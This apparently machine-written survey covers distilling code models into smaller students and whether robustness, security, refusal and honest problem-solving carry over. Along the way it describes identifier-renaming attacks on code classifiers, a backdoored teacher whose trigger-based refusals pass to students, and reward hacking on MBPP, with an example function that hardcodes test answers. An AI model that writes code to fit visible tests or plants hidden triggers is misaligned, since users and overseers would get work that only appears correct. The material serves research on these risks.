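# Distilling large code models into small ones, and whether robustness and safety carry over

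## Code models, distillation, and the properties at stake

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Developers use it to produce code models, the systems behind programming assistants, that are cheap enough to serve many users or small enough to run on a single machine.

Suppose a software team replaces its large code model with a distilled copy that scores almost as well on the standard programming benchmarks. Those scores show that the copy can still program, but not whether it handles unfamiliar variable names as well as the original, whether its code has more security holes, whether it still refuses to write malware, or whether it solves problems rather than merely passing the tests.

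A small model can write working code nearly as often as a large one but produce more code that is insecure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. With one attempt per task, Flash wrote working code nearly as often as Pro, but the share of its programs that worked and failed a security test was about six percentage points higher. They describe Flash as a smaller sibling of Pro, not as a distilled copy, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation has the same effect.

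Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still differ from it in truthfulness and ethical judgement. They suggest two causes. The training text may contain few examples of the behaviour in question, and a small model with limited capacity may favour the patterns that dominate that text. Their experiments used general language models, but both causes could apply equally to code models.

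### Models that classify code and models that write it

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A code language model is trained on large amounts of source code. It writes a program by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, OpenAI's Codex, made by training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Given the first line of a function and a comment describing its purpose, Codex writes the rest.

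Other code models return a label instead of a program. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. In vulnerability prediction, also called defect detection, it predicts whether a piece of code contains a flaw. These classifiers are small by current standards and distil well. In *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained student models that kept up to 98% of their teacher's performance with about 5% of its parameters.

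The distinction between classifiers and models that write code matters because a classifier only picks one of a few labels, often only two, while a model that writes code chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each choice affects the later ones. Robustness is a concern for both kinds of model, and models that write also raise concerns about insecure output, refusal and gaming of tests. The distinction has become somewhat less sharp. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) trains small text-writing models on explanations from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and uses them for clone detection, a classification task.

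### Distillation with soft labels

Ordinary training gives a model one correct answer per example. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed using the teacher's full set of probabilities, the soft labels, as the target. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

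$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes the unlikely answers more visible.

A teacher that has read `while i` might score three possible next tokens as 4 for `<`, 2 for `<=` and 0 for `+`. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2. A student trained on a single correct answer would learn only that `<` comes next, but with soft labels it can also learn that `<=` is a near miss and `+` a much worse guess. Hinton and his co-authors give a similar example, in which a good classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

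Training needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual one is KL divergence, which for teacher probabilities $p^t$ and student probabilities $p^s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^t \,\|\, p^s) = \sum_i p^t_i \log \frac{p^t_i}{p^s_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives too little probability to answers that the teacher considers likely. The complete loss, in the weighted form that Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) use in *Model Mimic Attack*, combines it with ordinary training on the correct answer $y$:

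$$L = \alpha \, \mathrm{CE}(y, p^s_{T=1}) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}(p^t_T \,\|\, p^s_T)$$

CE is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises, so the factor $T^2$ keeps that balance roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

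A student might give the same three tokens scores of 4, 0 and 2. It assigns `<` the same probability as the teacher does, 0.87, so the first term is the same as it would be for a perfect copy. But the student ranks the bad guess above the near miss, and the second term penalizes this error. The student's KL divergence from the teacher is about 0.15 at temperature 2, or 0.62 after multiplication by $T^2$, and training to reduce it pushes the student to correct the order.

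Soft labels can teach a student about cases it never sees. Hinton and his co-authors trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 errors when they trained it alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting that controlled how readily the student answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits. Such transfer is useful when the ability is wanted, but it also means that inspecting the training examples may not reveal everything a student will learn.

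### Distillation through generated text

Soft labels require access to the teacher's scores. *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes that companies offering a model through an API, an interface for sending it requests online, often withhold these scores. The practical alternative is sequence-level distillation, which collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes it as a dominant low-cost route to specialised ability, with small open models routinely learning from the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models. Sequence-level distillation and soft-label training on a fixed text are both off-policy, meaning that the student learns from text it did not write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

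Text generated by the teacher holds less information per token than soft labels. When the teacher in the example above writes `<`, the student's training data contain only that token, with no information about the alternatives. The token `<=` would appear in about one sample in eight, and `+` in about one in sixty. The student therefore sees many examples of the teacher's common habits but may see hardly any of its rare ones.

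An experiment on planted behaviour fits this account. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse to answer almost every time it appeared. Students that learned from the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students that learned from the teachers' scores could pick up substantially more. Transfer also depended on exposure to the trigger during training, so training on generated text can limit the transfer of a hidden behaviour but does not guarantee preventing it.

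### How researchers measure coding ability

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves with one attempt each, where "solves" means that the program passes a set of tests when run. Chen and colleagues defined the general version, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. They estimate it by drawing $n$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging over problems:

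$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For $k=1$ this reduces to $c/n$. A model that passes on 50 of 200 attempts at a problem scores 0.25 on it.

Two sets of problems, HumanEval and MBPP, recur throughout the literature. HumanEval, from the paper that introduced Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), has 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve, with three tests each.

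With so few tests, some wrong programs pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but it still passed every HumanEval test. Their tool, EvalPlus, generates many more test inputs and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. The extended benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have 80 and 35 times as many tests as the originals, according to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* page. On HumanEval+, the scores of 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Some rankings also reversed, so a gap of one or two points between a student and its teacher may not be reliable.

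### Four properties that benchmark scores leave out

Robustness is how far a model's answers stay correct when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For code, the natural test is to change a program without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming a variable, inserting lines that never run, or turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. *ReCode* (2022) collected more than 30 changes for testing models that write code, including rewordings of the task description. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions. GPT-5.2 got 99.24% right on the original code and 75.75% with the variables renamed. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, fell only from 97.20% to 93.88%, so smaller models are not always less robust.

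Comparing average accuracy before and after a change can also hide failures. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write checks for hardware designs, renaming raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points. Yet the model failed on 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right, because gains on other cases outweighed these failures in the average. Many robustness studies therefore consider only the inputs a model first handled correctly and report the share on which an attack makes it fail, called the attack success rate.

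Security concerns what an attacker can do with the code a model writes. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates functional correctness (doing the intended job) from security correctness (protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against hostile input). For example, a program that copies a user's message into a log file can pass an ordinary test, but if it leaves line breaks in the message, an attacker can forge log entries. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models failed a security test. Some defences in that study blocked the attack but also rejected valid input, so a fair measurement has to run both functional and security tests on the same program.

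Refusal means declining a harmful request, such as one for malware. HumanEval and MBPP contain no such requests, so a student could stop refusing entirely without its scores falling. The distillation data may not reveal the loss either. *Imprinting* (2026) tests this possibility by training students on science and engineering answers from three teachers: an unmodified one, one altered to accept harmful requests and one altered to avoid harm. All three students get the same questions, and the data contain no harmful requests or refusals. Any difference in how the students treat harmful requests must then come from how each teacher answers harmless ones.

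The fourth property is solving a task without reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. MBPP shows the model three tests along with each task, so a model could write code that fits only those tests. One problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, and the tests expect "false" for 70 and 23 and "true" for 73. A function that returns "true" for 73 and "false" for everything else passes all three, but it is wrong for 1, which also has the property. Austin and colleagues found that their models' solutions usually passed further tests, though occasionally one just returned the expected answers. Pass@1 cannot distinguish such a program from a real solution, so detecting it requires hidden tests. Someone must also read the code to tell whether a failure on those tests comes from a trick or an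 honest mistake.

A result on one property also does not predict the result on another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models on several measures of trustworthiness. On harmless prompts, toxic output was only slightly higher in the distilled models (20.28% against 17.72%), but stereotyped output was more than twice as high (10.50% against 4.91%). The distilled models leaked less private information, so an average of the three measures would hide these differences.

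### Two baselines for a student

A team replacing a teacher model with its student needs to compare the two, because its users will experience that difference. Isolating the effect of distillation requires comparing the student with the same small model before distillation. These comparisons can give opposite results. If 20% of the teacher's programs are insecure, compared with 30% of the student's and 40% of the original small model's, the switch makes the team's code less secure even though distillation made the small model safer.

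Spiess and colleagues tested three models before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The figures show the percentage of outputs each model predicted correctly.

| Small model | Original code | Altered syntax | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.25 → 40.00 | 9.27 → 40.45 | 11.13 → 35.50 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.00 → 62.63 | 35.53 → 60.25 | 34.38 → 61.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88 → 66.13 | 34.55 → 61.66 | 34.63 → 61.25 |

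Distillation raised accuracy by more than 25 points in every pair. Its effect on robustness depends on how the loss is measured. After renaming, two of the three students lost more points than their predecessors, but two of the three lost less as a share of their starting accuracy. R1 itself was not tested, so the table cannot show whether the students are more or less fragile than their teacher.

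Comparing the student with the earlier model also shows how much of its resemblance to the teacher existed before distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured how far a student and its teacher concentrate attention on the same sentences of a reasoning trace, the written working before an answer. On mathematics problems, their agreement was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after, so most of the agreement was already there.

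Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, used both the teacher and the original student as baselines for individual sentences. They took distilled models' answers to mathematics and science questions and computed how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Some sentences were much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, which suggests that the student learned them through distillation. Others were about equally probable under both, but distillation had made them more likely. In the two smaller students built on Qwen models, these boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. A fault in a distilled model can therefore originate in the original student and be strengthened by distillation, and comparing the distilled model with the teacher alone would not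 show this.

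## Compressed code classifiers keep their accuracy and lose robustness, 2019 to 2026

Before researchers compressed code models, they had tested whether robustness survives distillation in image and text classifiers. In the image experiments, a student could keep most of a robust teacher's resistance to attack. In the text experiments, and later in those on code, students came close to their teachers on ordinary inputs but usually failed more often than their teachers when an attacker altered the inputs.

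### Image classifiers and robust teachers

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, is slow because it creates a new attack at every training step and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a large network could be adversarially trained once and then pass its robustness to smaller networks by ordinary distillation.

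Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. An ordinary teacher labelled 94.75% of clean images correctly, but both it and its students scored 0% under attack. An adversarially trained teacher scored 76.54% on clean images and 44.46% under attack. A student with about a fifth as many parameters learned from this teacher's soft labels on clean images alone. It scored 76.86% on clean images and 38.21% under attack, or 86% of the teacher's robust accuracy.

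This did not work with every teacher. A larger teacher with slightly higher robust accuracy (45.75%) produced a student with only 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%. Mixing in the correct labels also reduced robustness, which a test on clean images alone would not reveal. When Goldblum and colleagues gave those labels a weight of just 5% in the loss, the first student's accuracy on clean images rose from 76.86% to 91.58%, but its robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 9.65%.

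Their remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), attacks the student during distillation. It is a different method from the similarly named Adversarial Knowledge Distillation, which trains code-writing students on deliberately difficult problems. In the notation used earlier for the distillation loss, but with $\alpha$ now weighting the teacher's term, ARD solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^s_T(x+\delta),\, p^t_T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p^s_T(x)\big)\right], \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p^s_T(x+\delta)\big)$$

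where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. For each image $x$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$, within a size limit $\epsilon$, that makes the student's answer as wrong as possible. The student then learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Ordinary distillation matches the two networks only on the training images themselves and leaves open what the student does with images very close to them. ARD trains the student on those nearby images too.

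With ARD, the same small student reached a robust accuracy of 50.22%, higher than its teacher's 44.46%. Training on attacks contributed more to this than the teacher did. The student still reached 44.61% when ARD used an ordinary teacher with no robustness, and 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher. Distilling a larger teacher took about 41 hours with ARD, compared with 5 hours on clean images.

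### Text classifiers and fragile teachers

Two years later, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, ran similar tests on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The TextFooler attack, which swaps words for similar ones until the model changes its answer, cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.3% to 12.4%. Two distilled students fell from 89.0% to 7.1% and from 90.7% to 6.2%. To fool the students, the attack changed about 14% of the words in a review, compared with 19% for BERT, and needed about 30% fewer queries to the model.

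Guo and colleagues suggest three reasons for the students' low robustness: a small model may have just enough capacity to fit natural text, a fragile teacher has little robustness to pass on, and the students' training did not target robustness. They tested the second by repeating the distillation with an adversarially trained BERT as the teacher, which scored 21.3% under attack instead of 12.4%. The student improved only from 7.1% to 7.3%. Adding altered reviews to the distillation data raised the student's score to 7.9%.

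Goldblum and colleagues also found robust teachers that passed on almost no robustness, although the main image result looks like the opposite of this one. The adversarially trained BERT was also a weak teacher of robustness, since it still failed on nearly four in five reviews. Neither experiment gives a reason to expect robustness from a student whose teacher lacks it.

Adversarial training of the student itself raised its score under attack from 7.1% to 22.0%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89.0% to 73.4%. RoSearch instead changes the student's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. It distils BERT into each proposed design, attacks the resulting student, and scores it on accuracy, robustness and size. It then bases new designs on the best ones. The student chosen for film reviews had 24 million parameters and scored 84.1% on ordinary reviews and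 45.8% under attack. Another student, for news articles, scored 90.3% on ordinary articles and 47.8% under attack, compared with BERT's 95.0% and 27.0%.

These students were more robust than their much larger teacher but lost five to eight points of accuracy. RoSearch used TextFooler both to select the students and to report their robustness, so they may be less robust against an attack that the search had not used.

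### How Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH shrink a code classifier

Researchers compressed code classifiers so that they could run in code editors on ordinary laptops. *Compressing Pre-trained Models of Code into 3 MB* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2022) started from CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that can be trained to classify code. CodeBERT takes up 476 megabytes and can take 1.5 seconds to make one prediction on a laptop. Developers experienced with Microsoft's Visual Studio recommend that an editor plug-in take up at most 50 megabytes, and preferably 3.

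Simpler compression methods cannot shrink CodeBERT to that size. Pruning removes parts of a network, but CodeBERT's vocabulary table alone would take up about 150 megabytes even if every layer were removed. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-bit version is still larger than 200 megabytes, and versions below 8 bits run faster only with special hardware or software. Shi and colleagues therefore designed a new, much smaller network and trained it by distillation.

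The method, Compressor, first chooses the architecture. It can vary the number of layers (1 to 12), the width of the network, the number of attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another), the width of the intermediate layers and the size of the vocabulary. There are about 11 million combinations, far too many to train and compare, so Compressor ranks designs by the number of arithmetic operations they perform, because models that compute more tend to be more capable. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, looks for the design that computes the most within the 3-megabyte limit. The search takes just over a second on average.

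To distil CodeBERT, Compressor runs unlabelled code through a version already trained on the task, then trains the small network on the resulting soft labels. The compressed CodeBERT kept 99.20% of the original's performance on clone detection and 96.15% on vulnerability prediction, and it ran 4.31 times as fast. Neither the search nor the training used altered code, so the method did not specifically train the small network to be robust.

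AVATAR, a later method from the same group, balances accuracy against speed and energy use while keeping the student at about 3 megabytes. *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* (Panichella, 2025) tested AVATAR's students on renamed code. ChatGPT-3.5 renamed each function and its inputs, using synonyms or spelling out abbreviations, so that `args` became `arguments`. A parser checked that the results were valid code, and Panichella inspected a sample by hand. AVATAR's students changed their predictions up to 440% more often than their teachers did. Programmers routinely rename code in these ways, so a vulnerability detector could miss a flaw merely because a programmer chose longer names.

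Panichella's own method, MORPH, makes robustness one of the goals of the search. It looks for designs that do well on four measures: size, number of operations, accuracy and the number of flips, meaning pieces of code on which renaming changes the student's prediction. If $S(v)$ is the student's prediction for code $v$ and $v'$ is the renamed version, the number of flips over a validation set $V$ is

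$$\left|\{v \in V : S(v) \neq S(v')\}\right|$$

A design that is best on one measure is rarely best on the others, so the search returns a set of compromises in which improving one measure means worsening another. Training every candidate to count its flips would take too long, so MORPH trains only a sample of designs, fits one statistical model to predict accuracy and another to predict flips, and uses these predictions to guide the search.

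Compared with AVATAR's students, MORPH's were 47% more robust by this measure and needed 25% fewer operations. Their accuracy was equal or up to 6% higher, and they were still about 3 megabytes. But Panichella's measure includes only one renamed version of each function, while an attacker who can query the model can try many.

### What repeated attacks do to the students

Awal, Rochan and Roy ran attacks of this stronger kind in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (2025, revised February 2026). Their teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also learned how data flow between variables. The students were AVATAR and MORPH versions of each. They tested clone detection on 4,000 test examples from BigCloneBench, a standard collection of code pairs, and vulnerability prediction on 2,732 C functions from two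 open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu.

All four attacks need only the model's outputs, and all aim to leave the program's behaviour unchanged:

- ALERT replaces variable names with natural-looking alternatives, up to 30 candidates per name, and keeps the replacements that most mislead the model.
- MHM samples replacement names at random over as many as 100 rounds and decides after each whether to keep the change.
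- WIR-Random works out which names influence the prediction most and replaces those first.
- CODA combines renaming with changes to the structure of the code, guided by examples to which the model gives a different label.

The table below shows accuracy in one column and attack success rates in the others. Each cell lists the percentages for the teacher, the AVATAR student and the MORPH student, in that order.

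| Task and teacher | Accuracy before attack | ALERT | MHM | WIR-Random | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 96.7 / 93.1 / 95.7 | 16.9 / 48.6 / 33.2 | 32.2 / 61.9 / 44.3 | 29.3 / 56.8 / 30.9 | 30.6 / 66.9 / 50.9 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 96.5 / 93.6 / 96.3 | 15.6 / 29.9 / 35.1 | 54.5 / 56.8 / 52.5 | 55.8 / 54.7 / 43.6 | 42.9 / 58.4 / 59.6 |
| Vulnerability prediction, CodeBERT | 61.7 / 60.6 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 90.6 / 64.8 | 64.1 / 90.8 / 79.9 | 42.2 / 89.6 / 74.5 | 78.9 / 84.3 / 72.3 |
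| Vulnerability prediction, GraphCodeBERT | 60.8 / 59.3 / 59.7 | 79.6 / 79.5 / 86.1 | 83.9 / 85.9 / 88.3 | 83.4 / 84.7 / 89.4 | 72.5 / 81.2 / 74.5 |

On clone detection, the CodeBERT teacher classifies 96.7% of the test cases correctly. The ALERT attack overturns 16.9% of those correct answers, leaving about 80% of all cases correct. The AVATAR student starts at 93.1% and loses 48.6% of its correct answers, which leaves about 48%. The attack thus widens the gap between teacher and student from less than four points to more than thirty. The MORPH student starts only one point behind its teacher and ends at about 64%.

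The student was more vulnerable than its teacher in 27 of the 32 comparisons in the table. Four of the five exceptions involve GraphCodeBERT. Its MORPH student for clone detection was less vulnerable than the teacher under MHM and clearly less vulnerable under WIR-Random, which overturned 43.6% of the student's correct answers and 55.8% of the teacher's. Its AVATAR students were less vulnerable than the teacher by about a point in one case and a tenth of a point in another. The fifth exception is the MORPH student of CodeBERT for vulnerability prediction, under CODA. GraphCodeBERT's students compare well partly because GraphCodeBERT itself is less robust than CodeBERT. On clone detection, WIR-Random overturned only 29.3% of CodeBERT's correct answers, although the two teachers are almost equally accurate.

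MORPH's advantage over AVATAR also depends on the teacher. Its CodeBERT students were more robust under every attack on both tasks, but its GraphCodeBERT students were more robust in only three of eight comparisons. MORPH had trained its students on the teacher's answers to renamed code and selected those whose predictions rarely flipped. Awal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the difference between a single renamed version and an attack that queries the model repeatedly. They also describe PIONEER, which uses examples from ALERT itself in its search. Its reported results are an 87.54% gain in robustness with a 1.67% loss of accuracy. They left PIONEER out of their tests because MORPH optimizes for more goals.

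The figures for vulnerability prediction need a more cautious reading because the teachers are right only about 60% of the time on a binary task where guessing would give 50%. CodeBERT's confidence in a prediction never reached 80%, so a small edit to the code could easily change its answer. A 90% attack success rate on such a model means that its correct predictions are easy to overturn, not that distillation has ruined a dependable detector.

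Awal and colleagues checked how much the attacks had changed the code, because heavy changes would make the comparison unfair. For clone detection, they measured the share of names and tokens replaced, the number of characters edited, and the similarity between the original and altered code, computed with CodeBERT. ALERT attacks on CodeBERT and its students replaced 9% to 11% of the names and at most 2.4% of all tokens, and similarity stayed above 98%. The altered code used against teachers did not differ significantly from that used against students in statistical tests.

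But those tests compare only a few averages, so they could miss a real difference. Under MHM, the average edit distance was 14 for the GraphCodeBERT teacher but 174 and 201 for its students. The check is convincing for CodeBERT under ALERT, where the robustness gap is also largest, but much less convincing for GraphCodeBERT.

### How often student and teacher disagree on ordinary code

Awal and colleagues also built a test, MetaCompress, that needs no attack. It gives teacher and student the same unaltered code and checks four relations between their outputs:

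1. The two models should predict the same label.
2. Their probabilities should be close, with a KL divergence of no more than 0.5.
3. Where the teacher is highly confident, for example at least 90%, the student should choose the same label with at least that confidence.
4. When the test cases are grouped by the teacher's confidence, student and teacher should be about equally accurate within each group.

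A student can match its teacher's label with much less confidence. For one function in the vulnerability data, the teacher gave a 99% probability of a flaw and the student gave 51%. Both correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but the student was close to guessing. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.62, so the pair satisfies the first relation, which compares labels, but violates the second, which compares probabilities.

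On clone detection, the students chose a different label from the teacher in only 3% to 7% of cases. On vulnerability prediction, they did so in 29% to 36% of cases. Their overall accuracy was still within three points of the teacher's, which is possible because two models can reach the same score by classifying different functions correctly.

The highest figure in the study, 62%, comes from a single combination, GraphCodeBERT compressed with AVATAR for vulnerability prediction, on the third relation. When the teacher was at least 90% confident, the student failed to give the same label with the same confidence in 62% of cases. In many of these cases, the student may have given the same label with less confidence. Across all test cases, this student chose a different label from the teacher 36% of the time.

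The 36% disagreement rate that Awal and colleagues measured is close to what two separately trained models would show. In a study of distillation for code understanding, Wang and colleagues trained small models of the same size with and without a teacher. They used a version of the same vulnerability data but a different teacher, UniXcoder. A model with 7 million parameters trained only on the correct labels gave the same prediction as UniXcoder in 69.7% of cases. Ordinary distillation raised this to 73.6%, and a method that also matches the teacher's internal representations raised it to 75.6%. Most of the agreement thus came from learning the same task.

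A distilled model can be right when it disagrees with the original. With only two labels, one of the models must be right whenever they differ, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the distilled 7-million-parameter model was right in 46% of those cases. A team can therefore use MetaCompress to find out that its new model will behave differently from the old one, which matters if other software relies on the old behaviour, but not to show that the new model is worse. The attack results are better evidence of a loss because they count only answers that were correct to begin with.

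Some of the disagreement may also arise because the compressed models learned from different copies of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT than the ones they were compared with. Awal and colleagues trained the teachers themselves but used compressed models that the developers of the three methods had published.

### Small size or distillation

Awal and colleagues attribute the students' fragility to a failure to imitate their teachers closely. Their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of size, because it includes no small model trained without a teacher for comparison. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) makes this comparison for language models, testing distilled models with 66 million parameters alongside models of similar size trained without distillation. Wang and colleagues trained small code models with and without distillation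 but did not attack them.

Results from outside code are inconclusive. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) describe enlarging a network as a known way to improve its robustness, but found that experiments on compressed networks had contradictory results.

Some of the experiments described above allow a partial answer. Goldblum and colleagues distilled their robust image classifier into a new network of the same size, using clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 44.46% to 40.13%, compared with 38.21% when they distilled it into the much smaller network, so about two thirds of the loss occurred without any reduction in size. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a distilled student with 6.4 million parameters was no more fragile than one with 67 million (7.1% against 6.2% under attack), and the 24-million-parameter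 student from their search was far more robust than either.

AVATAR's and MORPH's students of CodeBERT are both distilled and about the same size, yet the ALERT attack succeeded against 48.6% of one student's correct answers and 33.2% of the other's. Small size may make robustness harder to achieve, but the student's design and training inputs also make a large difference. A student trained to match its teacher only on unaltered code gets no training on the same code with renamed identifiers.

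Quantization also lets researchers study compression without changing a model's architecture or training. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared 12 code-writing models, ranging from 350 million to 33 billion parameters, before and after quantization. Their attacks altered only the English in each task, not any code it contained. One capitalized random letters, another replaced words with synonyms, and the third translated the text into German and back. In one case, the translation changed "a given number of lists" to "a specified number of lists". The original DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B then wrote a program that returned the length of the input, while the quantized version still correctly counted the lists in it.

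Fang and colleagues compared how far pass@1 fell under attack in the original and quantized versions of each model. The quantized version lost less in 65 of the 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original lost less in 54 (42.86%), with 7 ties. They conclude that quantization often improves robustness, but this is too strong. If each untied comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Many of the comparisons also overlap, because they score the same programs with a shorter and a longer set of tests. The results do show that quantization caused no general loss of robustness. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters tended to benefit from quantization, while those with more than 7 billion often did better in their original form.

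This evidence suggests that not every kind of compression makes a code model fragile. It is of little use for judging small networks, because a quantized model keeps all its parameters and only stores them less precisely, while a 3-megabyte student of CodeBERT has far fewer parameters and has learned the task anew.

### From classifiers to models that write code

The compressed classifiers are an extreme case. Their files are about 160 times smaller than their teachers', and they learn a single task without the teachers' broad training on code. The students that developers use to write code typically have billions of parameters and are trained on a great deal of code before distillation. They have more capacity and have already learned more about what a variable name can and cannot affect. The large loss of robustness in AVATAR's students is therefore a poor predictor of how much robustness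 these larger students lose.

A successful attack also means something different for a classifier than for a code generator. To defeat a clone detector, an attacker only has to push one probability across the midpoint. An attack on a generator succeeds only if the program it writes doesn't work. Because a program can be correct in many forms, an altered prompt may change half of the program's tokens and leave it working, but a single wrong token can also break it. Attack success rates for the two kinds of model therefore can't be compared directly.

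The compression methods also can't be applied to generative models unchanged. Awal and colleagues note that Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH compare one set of scores from the teacher with one from the student, which is difficult for generated programs because two of them usually differ in length. Wang and colleagues left large generative models out of their study for a similar reason. Training the student on the teacher's soft labels at each token of a fixed text avoids this problem, but the student still learns only how the teacher handles that text, not how it handles an altered version.

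The classifier experiments are more useful as a guide to testing. MORPH's students did well when tested on one renaming per function, but much worse against attacks that tried many. Most robustness tests of code-writing students are the easier kind. The DeepSeek-R1 students that Spiess and colleagues tested lost at most five points to renaming, but the renamings were fixed rather than chosen by repeatedly querying the student to find its weak points.

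## Training small models on code, reasoning and agent records written by large ones, 2023 to 2026

Small code models usually learn from larger ones by sequence-level distillation, which means training on text that the larger models wrote. Since 2023, this text has expanded from short answers to long reasoning traces, and then to full records of agents' work. Benchmark scores rose with each change, but few of the experiments measured anything else, such as robustness or safety.

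### From a list of problems to a trained student

The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers collect programming problems, or have a model invent them.
2. The teacher answers each problem, once or several times.
3. The developers filter the answers. They may run tests and discard the programs that fail, have a model grade the answers, or keep everything.
4. They fine-tune the student, which means that they continue the training of an existing model on the new examples.

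For a problem $x$ and a teacher's answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, fine-tuning minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p^s_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p^s_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token. Because the earlier tokens also come from the teacher, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes, a gap that on-policy methods such as SWE-OPD try to close. It also usually learns each problem in a single wording.

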